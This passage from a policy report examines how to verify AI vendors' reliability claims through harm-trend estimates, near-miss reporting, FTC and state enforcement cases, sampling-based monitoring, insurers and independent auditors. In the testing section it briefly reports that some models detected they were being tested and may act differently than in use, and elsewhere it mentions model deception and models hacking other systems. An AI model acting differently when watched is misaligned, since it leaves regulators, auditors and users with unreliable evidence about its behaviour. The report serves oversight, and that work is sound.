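| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
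| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

Under this method, this pattern counts as "mitigating". The researchers also estimated how uncertain each number was and ran simulations with different values. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6% of the simulations, "escalating" (both exposure and harm per use had risen) in 9.8%, and inconclusive in 31.6%.

The totals are much less reliable than the trend. No company publishes the number of such conversations, so the researchers took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have them and applied it to all chatbots. They based the share of harmful responses on OpenAI's test scores, but that test used deliberately difficult conversations, so the true share may be far below 60% or 33%.

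An error of the same proportion in both years would not affect the trend. If the true shares were a tenth as large in both years, harm per conversation would still have fallen by nearly half. But the trend also depends on OpenAI's scores, so the method can't test whether OpenAI's claimed improvement is real. Researchers would need a separate record of how ChatGPT responded to actual users to test that.

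The method can also give no answer, which is often the right result. The researchers couldn't classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how often they try and fail.

### Should near misses count?

Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries systematically track near misses, but no comparable system is widely used for AI. Near misses can reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone, as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. They are also more common than injuries, so analysts can measure their rate sooner. It takes about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%. If a product causes one injury and 50 near misses per million uses, analysts would need 96 million uses to estimate the injury rate that precisely, but only about 2 million to estimate the near-miss rate.

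Near-miss rates can substitute for injury rates only if near misses predict injuries. A software update could eliminate hundreds of harmless hesitations without preventing any crashes, which would lower the near-miss rate but leave the injury rate unchanged.

Companies that look harder for near misses will also find more. Suppose one company has 500 near misses a year and detects 80%, while another has 1,000 and detects 10%. The first would report 400 and the second 100, so the more dangerous product would seem four times safer. If regulators or customers used these counts to compare companies, they would give the first company a reason to stop looking.

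Near-miss reporting also requires staff to sort real warnings from false ones, and Sidhu and colleagues expect this work to grow as AI systems and their monitoring expand. Finding near misses in chatbot conversations may require companies to store and search very personal messages, which would reduce users' privacy.

A law can reduce these problems by naming the specific events that companies must report. California, for example, requires reports of certain kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. Similar rules for other products might cover every illegal pass of a school bus, or every alert that sends police to the wrong car. Regulators could use such reports to look for hazards, but they could compare companies only if those companies detect the events in the same way.

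### What would expose a gap

Suppose a vendor claims one serious injury per million uses, and a regulator receives reports of 12 such injuries in a year. If customers used the product 12 million times, the record matches the claim. If they used it 3 million times, the rate is four times the claimed one, and a product that met the claim would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing 12 or more injuries. The regulator can't tell these cases apart without knowing the number of uses, and outsiders can't unless the regulator publishes both the injury count and the number of uses for a named product.

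| Record | Must a company first link the AI to serious harm? | Exposure | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's self-driving filings | No, it reports every collision | Annual mileage | Yes |
| EU, Article 73 | Yes | None | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | For most categories | None | No |
| AI Incident Database | No, an allegation is enough | None | Yes |

California's self-driving rules are the only ones in the table that let outsiders calculate a rate. They also leave less to the company's judgment, because it's much easier to establish that a car hit something than that its software was to blame. A rule for police technology could work the same way, with each department publishing how many alerts it received and how many proved wrong. These counts would leave out errors that nobody notices, such as missed tumours in medical AI, so someone would also have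 to check a sample of cases.

The EU could still collect much of this information through Article 72, which requires companies to gather data on how high-risk products perform after sale. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how to analyze the data. The July 2026 changes removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead require it to publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. If the template included each claimed accuracy figure, the matching figure from the field, and the amount of use it was based on, a regulator could check a claim without waiting for someone to be hurt.

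## What penalties follow a misleading reliability claim?

US regulators can challenge an accuracy claim even if no one has been hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive marketing under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and states have similar consumer laws. In the main AI accuracy cases, vendors had to change their advertising but paid no fine.

### Evidence has to come before the claim

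A company needs a reasonable basis for a performance claim when it makes the claim. *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?* (Ensor, 2024), an FTC guide for businesses, warns that testing a product afterwards isn't enough. The FTC can therefore challenge a claim because it is false or because the company lacked adequate evidence for it.

Suppose a vendor advertises 95% sensitivity without testing anything, and a hospital later measures 96%. The figure was about right, but the vendor had no basis for it. Now suppose another vendor runs a sound test, advertises the 95% it found, and then learns that a hospital measured 80%. Its claim had support at first, but would probably become misleading if the vendor kept advertising 95% without mentioning the hospital's result.

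Field data can help prove that a claim is false, or that the vendor tested its product under the wrong conditions or knew about failures.

### Four settlements

| Vendor and product | Claim | Evidence against it | Main changes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners (FTC, 2024) | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons in schools; many false alarms | No unsupported claims; some schools may cancel contracts |
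| IntelliVision, face recognition (FTC, 2025) | Among the most accurate on the market, with no gender or racial bias | Results of US government tests | Competent testing before any accuracy claim |
| Workado, AI text detector (FTC, 2025) | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% accurate on non-academic text | Adequate evidence before any accuracy claim |
| Pieces Technologies, clinical summaries (Texas, 2024) | Less than one severe error per 100,000 | A state investigation | Explain its metrics or hire an auditor |

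Workado's 98.3% figure came from a test that didn't match how customers used the product. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts. Workado took the figure from their results on academic text, but offered the detector to marketers, students and other writers without testing it on the kind of text those customers submitted. The model's developers had also published results showing that it caught only 53.2% of AI-written passages in non-academic text.

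The FTC's summary of the case, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), calls this 53% "accuracy", but it is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written passages it caught. The complaint compares the detector to a coin toss, which would wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the 53.2% comes from the same test as the 74.5% accuracy, and half the passages were AI-written, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of human writing. It was therefore much better than a coin toss, though far less accurate than Workado claimed.

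The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires Workado to keep its evidence for any accuracy claim and to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", so an old test might not support a claim about an updated product. Workado neither admits nor denies the allegations.

The Evolv case relied more on field evidence. According to the FTC, Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools, and in October 2022 they failed to detect a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC didn't specify in its announcement whether that was 50% of people scanned or 50% of alarms, so readers can't compare it with the New York subway pilot's false alarm rate, which was 4.29% of scans.

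Evolv had also advertised a report by a sports security center as "fully independent" validation. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting test results or accuracy.

The FTC required evidence for IntelliVision's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, even though the claim contained no figure. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST test results undermined the company's claims. IntelliVision had also said it trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

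### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure. The state's investigation found these rates "likely inaccurate", but the article gives no measured rate for comparison.

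Such a low rate is very hard to verify. If it applies to whole summaries, then by the rule of three, reviewers would need to check 300,000 of them and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It told The HIPAA Journal that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations by severity (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). This is a reasonable point, because a company could get a much lower rate than a rival by defining "severe" more narrowly. But a hospital can't interpret the rate without knowing the definition.

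The settlement requires Pieces to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, or to have a third-party auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also tell customers about known risks and limitations. These duties last five years, though Pieces says the state can end them earlier if the company asks.

### Why the FTC collected no money

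The FTC brought the Evolv case under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section allows only injunctions against present or future violations. Ferguson notes that Section 19(b) allows the FTC to seek compensation for past harm.

Some schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but Evolv could keep what they had already paid. FTC Commissioner Ferguson supported this remedy but considered it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority, while Commissioner Holyoak (2024) backed the complaint but opposed the cancellations.

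A company that breaks a final FTC order can face fines, which in IntelliVision's case could reach $51,744 per violation. A vendor therefore risks much more by repeating a misleading claim after an order than by making it the first time.

### Did the FTC's stance change in 2025 and 2026?

The FTC continued to pursue unsupported accuracy claims after its leadership changed in 2025. It had announced the Evolv and IntelliVision cases in late 2024 with 5–0 votes. Ferguson, who supported the Evolv settlement in full, was chairman when the FTC voted 3–0 to finalize the Workado order in August 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a law firm article, also treats that order as a continuation of earlier policy.

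Some senators and consumer groups had asked the FTC to investigate Tesla's marketing, but as of May 2026 the agency had taken no enforcement action against the company.

### California's ruling on Tesla's marketing

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it could threaten Tesla's sales. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had also advertised that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV didn't need crash data to show that this claim was misleading, because the cars couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles.

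The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the dealer license suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

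Tesla is also suing the DMV to overturn the ruling. It argues that the agency never proved the names misled consumers, according to EVMagz. Tesla had earlier argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The ruling came more than four and a half years after the marketing in question began in May 2021.

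### Lawsuits from buyers and crash victims

Buyers have had trouble suing Tesla as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order letting thousands of Californians bring class actions over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The judges found the plaintiffs couldn't show that every buyer had seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. But few buyers are likely to sue alone if the legal costs would exceed what they paid for the software.

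Crash victims can seek much larger sums. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla driver using Autopilot bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Electrek.

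Tesla has appealed the verdict. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the $43 million in compensation, which would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society.

In a case more directly about Tesla's claims, the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died when his Tesla hit a fire truck in 2023, alleged that the company's marketing had led him to trust Autopilot too much. The judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let the family pursue claims over Elon Musk's statement that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla blamed Mendoza for ignoring its warnings. It settled on confidential terms before a jury could decide, according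 to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### Which agency is responsible for Tesla's safety statistics?

None of these cases decided whether Tesla's crash statistics are misleading. When Reuters asked about them in May 2026, NHTSA referred questions about the company's safety claims to the FTC, which declined to comment.

NHTSA collects crash reports but leaves advertising to the FTC. The FTC can act without its own crash data because Tesla must have a reasonable basis for its claims. The FTC could ask for the analysis behind the sevenfold figure and examine whether comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes provides that basis.

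Tesla often points to its disclaimers when people sue it over serious accidents. It states on its website that FSD requires "active driver supervision" and does not make the car autonomous. This disclaimer may help Tesla defend against a claim that it promised a self-driving car, but it doesn't show that the crash comparison is fair. Tesla's acknowledgment that its estimate of the US average could be too high or too low is more relevant to that comparison. However, a general warning about uncertainty may not excuse a known mismatch that exaggerates the result about threefold.

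### Do these penalties deter misleading claims?

A penalty has to be large to deter a vendor that expects to escape notice. Suppose an inflated accuracy figure would earn a vendor $2 million in extra profit, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator would act. The penalty would need to exceed $20 million to make the claim unprofitable on average. An order to correct the advertising could still reduce sales and lead to legal costs, but the total loss would probably be much less than $20 million.

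State fines may also be too small. Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). If each of the four hospitals in the Pieces case had counted as one violation, the maximum would have been $40,000. Pieces had announced $25 million in new funding about a week before the settlement. A court might instead count every advertisement or sale, which could make the total much higher. States are now suing OpenAI, and the outcome may show how broadly such laws can apply.

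Even the $243 million verdict is only about 0.015% of Tesla's $1.6 trillion market value, though repeated verdicts of that size could become expensive. The threat to Tesla's dealer license seems to have worked faster. Tesla had disputed the allegations for years, but it complied within the 60-day deadline.

Customers may not punish a vendor for misleading claims. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that schools and venues stayed with Evolv and were highly satisfied. They may have found the scanners useful despite the exaggerated claims. In 2024, Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. The contract was too recent to qualify for cancellation under the settlement.

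Enforcement is also easier when someone has already measured the product's performance. The FTC could use the Norwegian students' results against Workado. Without such evidence, an agency has to find out about a doubtful claim and then ask the vendor for proof. Settlements leave courts few opportunities to decide how much proof is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards for evidence of AI performance are still developing.

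### Could penalties discourage vendors from publishing figures?

Vendors could reasonably worry that publishing a reliability figure makes them easier to sue. Texas investigated Pieces after it published an error rate, but would have had no figure to challenge from a rival that published nothing. If penalties were severe and the standard of proof unclear, cautious companies might stop publishing useful data.

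The settlements reduce this risk because they allow companies to publish figures they can support. Workado could have advertised 98.3% accuracy on academic text, as long as it made clear that the figure didn't apply to marketing copy. Vague claims can still draw enforcement, as IntelliVision's did. But a company that makes no performance claims avoids most of this scrutiny, so advertising law can't force vendors to disclose how well their products work.

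### Contracts that tie payment to performance

Customers can write penalties into their contracts that apply without proof of deception. A school could reserve the right to cancel if a scanner misses a weapon in a test or raises too many false alarms. Schools with such a clause might have been able to leave their Evolv contracts about two years before the FTC settlement.

One documented penalty is in New York's contract with SoundThinking, which gives the city a credit worth two weeks of fees when ShotSpotter misses its detection targets. If the system missed its targets in a borough every quarter, the credits would total eight weeks of fees, or about 15% of what the city pays for that borough in a year.

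This contract rewards false alerts, but penalizing only false alerts would encourage the company to send alerts only when it was very confident, and so miss more shootings. A contract therefore needs targets for both sensitivity and positive predictive value.

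## How could independent monitoring test vendors' claims?

A performance target in a contract is useful only if someone can check, without relying on the vendor, whether the system meets it. An independent monitor measures field performance without depending on the vendor for data, funding or permission to publish. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that outside tests of AI are often one-off events. The participants also asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the results.

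### A monitoring system in five steps

A workable system could run like this:

1. The vendor registers its claim before anyone measures it. The entry names the event, exposure, population, conditions, comparator and product version, and says how to count cases that nobody can resolve.
2. The vendor or its customers report exposure on a schedule, because a law or contract requires it.
3. The monitor draws a random sample of cases, and people who don't work for the vendor judge them.
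4. The monitor publishes the results on fixed dates, whatever they are.
5. If the product falls short by a set amount, the vendor must correct the claim, the customer restricts how it uses the product, or a regulator orders a recall.

Registration stops a vendor from changing a definition after seeing the results, or from running ten tests and publishing the best one. It also gives the monitor a specific claim to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It notes that outsiders have so far mostly measured these models rather than confirmed the companies' claims about them, partly because the claims are often too vague to confirm. A vendor could still register a trivial claim that it is sure to meet. Customers can prevent this by refusing to buy a detector unless its maker registers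 both a sensitivity and a positive predictive value.

Monitors can often easily get data on exposure, or how much a system is used, from customers. NHTSA declined to require carmakers to report mileage, but a city already knows how many alerts it receives, and a hospital knows how many patients it screens.

Vendors may object that monitoring would expose trade secrets. A monitor can test most accuracy claims without seeing how the product works, because it needs only the inputs, the product's answers and the right answers. Where secrets matter, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR has read the full version of one AI developer's safety document and said publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. A monitor could do the same for the crash narratives that Tesla withholds.

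Privacy is a harder problem, because the judges may need to see patients' scans or private conversations. Rao and colleagues point out that companies can't legally share some activity logs without users' consent, and that times and other details can identify people even in reports without names. The judges could work on the hospital's or vendor's computers and take away only the counts. The monitor would then need to check that nobody had removed unfavorable cases first, for example by comparing the number of alerts on the vendor's system with the number in the city's dispatch log.

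### How many alerts would a city have to check?

Suppose a city uses a gunshot detector whose maker claims that 97% of its alerts are correct, and the city wants to test this to within three percentage points. The usual formula for the sample size, at 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected share of correct alerts and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.97 and d = 0.03, the city needs a sample of 125 alerts. But the formula is unreliable for shares this close to 100%. If 121 of the 125 alerts were correct, the exact 95% interval would run from about 92% to 99%, so its lower end would be almost five points below the measured share. A sample of about 250 brings the lower end within three points.

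If the true share were only 60%, a sample of 250 alerts would measure it to within about six percentage points, which is more than enough to refute the claim. To measure the share to within three points whatever its value, the city would need 1,068 alerts, which is the number the formula gives when p is 0.5.

The city also needs a rule for when to reject the claim. The table gives the number of wrong alerts that would justify doing so.

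| Alerts checked | Claim fails at | Chance of failing a product that is 97% right | Chance of failing a product that is 94% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14 wrong | 2% | 64% |
| 500 | 24 wrong | 2% | 89% |
| 1,068 | 44 wrong | 2% | Over 99% |

Checking 500 alerts seems a reasonable compromise. If two experts each spend five minutes on every recording, the work takes about 83 hours. New York's police spent about five times as long in a single month on alerts without a confirmed shooting, so the time required is a weak objection to this kind of test. It is a much stronger objection to testing for errors as rare as the one in 100,000 that Pieces advertised.

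The city should spread the sample over the year, at about 42 alerts a month, because fireworks make early summer unusual. It should also pick alerts at random after the company has sent them, so that the company can't take special care with the sampled ones.

### When the judges don't know either

A larger sample doesn't help with cases that the judges can't resolve. Suppose they judge 435 of the 500 alerts correct and 15 wrong, but can't decide about the other 50. The true share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 87% to 97%. Under ShotSpotter's method, the 50 would count as correct, while a critic could count them all as false, so the registered claim has to include a rule for them. Police logs would be a poor substitute for expert judges, since New York's officers couldn't confirm or rule out most alerts.

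The judges also make mistakes, and these matter most when the claimed accuracy is high. Suppose they mislabel 2% of correct alerts as wrong and 2% of wrong alerts as correct. A detector that is right 97% of the time would then appear right 95.1% of the time. In a sample of 500 alerts, the judges would count about 24 as wrong instead of 15, and the honest vendor would fail the test more often than not.

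The city can correct for this by mixing in recordings of known gunfire and known fireworks. If these reveal that the judges err 2% of the time in each direction, the corrected share is:

true share = (measured share − 0.02) ÷ 0.96

This correction turns the 95.1% back into 97%, but it works only if the known recordings are about as hard to classify as the real alerts.

Rao and colleagues, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, list the lack of correct answers to check against as one of the main problems. They cite research describing correct labels for field data as often late, costly or unavailable. Gunshot recordings are fairly easy to check, because an expert can judge one in minutes. When software scores a mammogram as normal, it may take two years to find out whether it was right.

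According to the report, companies also lack agreed baselines and thresholds, so it is unclear how far performance must fall before someone has to act. One participant said people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Others worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking only where data are plentiful. A city would make this mistake if it checked alerts but never looked for missed shootings.

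### Tuning the product to pass the test

Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are pressured to meet it. For example, a gunshot-detection company could make the city's 500 alerts look very accurate by dismissing every doubtful sound.

To prevent this, the city could also measure sensitivity by firing test shots at times and places that the company doesn't know in advance. It could set a separate consequence for each result. If 24 alerts were wrong, the company might have to publish the measured range and stop advertising 97%. If the result were much worse, such as 100 wrong alerts, the city might stop sending armed officers based on an alert alone. If sensitivity were far below the registered figure, the city might be allowed to cancel the contract.

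Chatbots are harder to test in secret. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may act differently in tests than in use. Sampling real conversations avoids this problem but intrudes more on privacy.

### Can software do the monitoring?

Software can monitor every case, not just the sample that people can judge. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how well automated monitoring worked at Microsoft, whose cloud services include OpenAI's GPT models, using hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024.

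| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to fix (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The people who reported these incidents included Microsoft's engineers and customers. Most incidents were failures of the service rather than harm to anyone. Among the severe ones, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% a failed deployment and 14.5% "invalid inference", meaning the model's output was wrong or unusable. This last group is the closest to the errors that accuracy claims cover, and users often had to report these incidents.

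Automated monitoring has probably improved since early 2024. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview then, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The 38.3% also covers only incidents that software or a person detected, so it leaves out wrong answers that both missed.

An independent monitor would need automated checks, a random sample and a way for people to report problems. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Sidhu and colleagues write that no single organization can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered among model developers, cloud providers and the companies that build products on those models.

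### Who pays in other fields, and who holds the data?

Other fields have had outside monitors for decades, and they differ mainly in who pays and who controls the data.

| Model | Who pays | Who holds the data | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential near-miss reports in US aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | NASA, which removes names | Warnings about hazards before they cause a crash |
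| US accident investigators | The federal government | The investigators | Safety recommendations to regulators and companies |
| Australia's joint replacement registry | The government, which recovers the cost from implant makers | A surgeons' association | Early evidence against a hip implant that its maker later recalled |
| Insurers | Policyholders | Insurers hold the claims, operators the mileage | A second way to compare Waymo with human drivers |
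| City auditors | Taxpayers | The police, who must open their logs | Publication of New York's gunshot confirmation rates |

The auditors had access to the police logs but no authority to make the police department follow their advice. An audit is also a single event. A monitor with a fixed schedule would have published a confirmation rate every quarter, so residents could have seen whether it was improving.

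### Aviation's near-miss reports and accident investigators

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can confidentially report near misses to NASA. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, pays for the system but doesn't learn who filed a report. It generally won't penalize people for an unintentional violation if they reported it promptly.

A similar system for AI could take reports from nurses, dispatchers and the remote workers who assist robotaxis. They often see an error before it hurts anyone, but may fear blame or dismissal if they report it. Like other voluntary reports, theirs couldn't be used to calculate an error rate.

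The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately from the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the company. It can't write rules, and regulators may reject its recommendations. But it can find causes that citation counts would not show, such as the remote worker's mistake in the Austin school bus case.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on monitors who depend on the companies they monitor. The FAA delegated more and more of its work to manufacturers, until Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests perceived "undue pressure" from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification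 in 2020.

The survey figures suggest that a vendor's employees are poor judges of its claims even when their formal duty is to the public, though the figures don't prove that independent inspectors would have caught the fault.

### Registries and the device makers' objections

A clinical registry follows everyone who receives a treatment, so it has the total number of patients, which MAUDE lacks. Australia's registry of joint replacements found that one metal hip implant, DePuy's ASR, needed repeat surgery unusually often. A single surgeon would have seen too few failures to notice the pattern. The maker recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

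A registry for cancer-detection software could work much the same way. For each scan, it would record the product, the version, the score and the radiologist's decision, and link the patient to later cancer diagnoses. This would reveal many of the missed tumours that almost never become incident reports. Hospitals treat different patients, so the registry would also need to record case mix to compare products fairly.

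Device makers have resisted new monitoring schemes. After the FDA asked how to measure AI devices' performance in use, several industry groups urged it to rely on existing quality-management rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The trade association AdvaMed warned of unnecessary regulatory burden. The endoscope maker Olympus said manufacturers already collect and assess device logs and complaints.

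If makers already have these data, sharing them with a registry should cost less than the industry groups fear. But existing rules leave each maker to monitor its own product. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to go further than the makers do by adding details about AI-specific risks to its reporting system, which mainly sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths.

### What insurers can measure

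An insurer loses money if it underestimates a product's risk, so it has good reason to measure that risk accurately. Its claims data also include harm that the vendor didn't have to report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's study with Swiss Re found nine property-damage claims, 88% fewer than for human drivers, and only two bodily injury claims.

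The study counted two injury claims and reported a 92% reduction compared with human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have had about 25. Because there were only two claims, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 71% to 99%. This is strong evidence of an advantage, but its size is much less certain than "92%" suggests. The study also wasn't independent of Waymo.

Insurers have had to find ways of using thin data, because they must set a price before they know the risk. They use "credibility" methods, which combine a product's own record in one place with its average elsewhere. In the simplest version, the weight on the local record is:

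weight = exposure ÷ (exposure + K)

K is large when local results are noisy and small when places really differ. Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights given to local records ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even in the area with the most informative record, more than half of the estimate came from elsewhere.

The same method could help with products that change before a study ends. Jang describes each software release as an abrupt change in the risk the insurer covers. Suppose a gunshot detector's old version was right 97% of the time, and 92 of the new version's first 100 judged alerts are right. If K is 300, the new record gets a weight of 0.25, and the estimate is 95.75%. After 900 alerts at 92%, the weight would be 0.75 and the estimate 93.25%.

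Pooling results across versions gives the monitor a usable figure soon after an update, but it can hide a serious new fault. For example, combining results from Waymo's August 2025 release with those from older versions would have made its school bus problem look smaller. A monitor should therefore publish the new version's own results next to the pooled estimate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, and that a major release or serious incident trigger a new review. They also mention stampr-AI, a tool that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" and could alert a monitor to an unannounced update.

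Insurers can't replace the other monitors. They have little reason to publish what they learn, and they can profit from a dangerous product by charging more to cover it. Their data also omit harm for which nobody files a claim, such as the hours police waste on false alerts.

### Keeping the monitor independent

If vendors choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues warn that such audits could become "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. AI evaluators have another reason to please a company, because they need its cooperation to test its next model.

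The alternatives include payment by insurers, by a regulator-managed fund, or through a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The advantage of a levy is that vendors pay but can't switch to a more lenient auditor. Even a 0.2% levy on a product with $50 million in annual sales would raise $100,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 1,000 hours of expert time, enough to check 6,000 gunshot alerts as described above.

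Assessors can lose their independence even when vendors don't pay them. The FAA's history with Boeing suggests that this can happen to a regulator, and staff may expect to work later for the companies they now assess. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and a separate body that audits the auditors. Vendors could correct factual errors before publication but couldn't influence the conclusions.

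### The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement follows the AI safety accord they signed with President Trump in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

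These audits will mainly examine companies' controls. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. The outside auditor assesses whether those controls work.

An auditor could therefore report that a company reliably detects attempts by its models to break into other computers. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't show how often a chatbot gives a suicidal user a harmful answer, or whether a coding tool's changes are good enough to use. The accord also covers only the training and deployment of frontier models, so it doesn't apply to sepsis alerts, license plate readers or gunshot detectors.

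The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would be broader. They would check companies' own claims and look at unintended behavior, such as false medical information, and social harms, such as encouraging self-harm. But they would focus on safety and security, so they might not cover claims about ordinary accuracy.

The auditors' independence is also uncertain. The companies will hire them, and under the accord they report to a committee of the company's board, so the public may not see the results. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the commitments are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

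Finding enough qualified auditors may also be difficult. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. They defined four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The two highest levels weren't yet feasible. Readers of the first audits will therefore need to know the level of assurance as well as whether the company passed.
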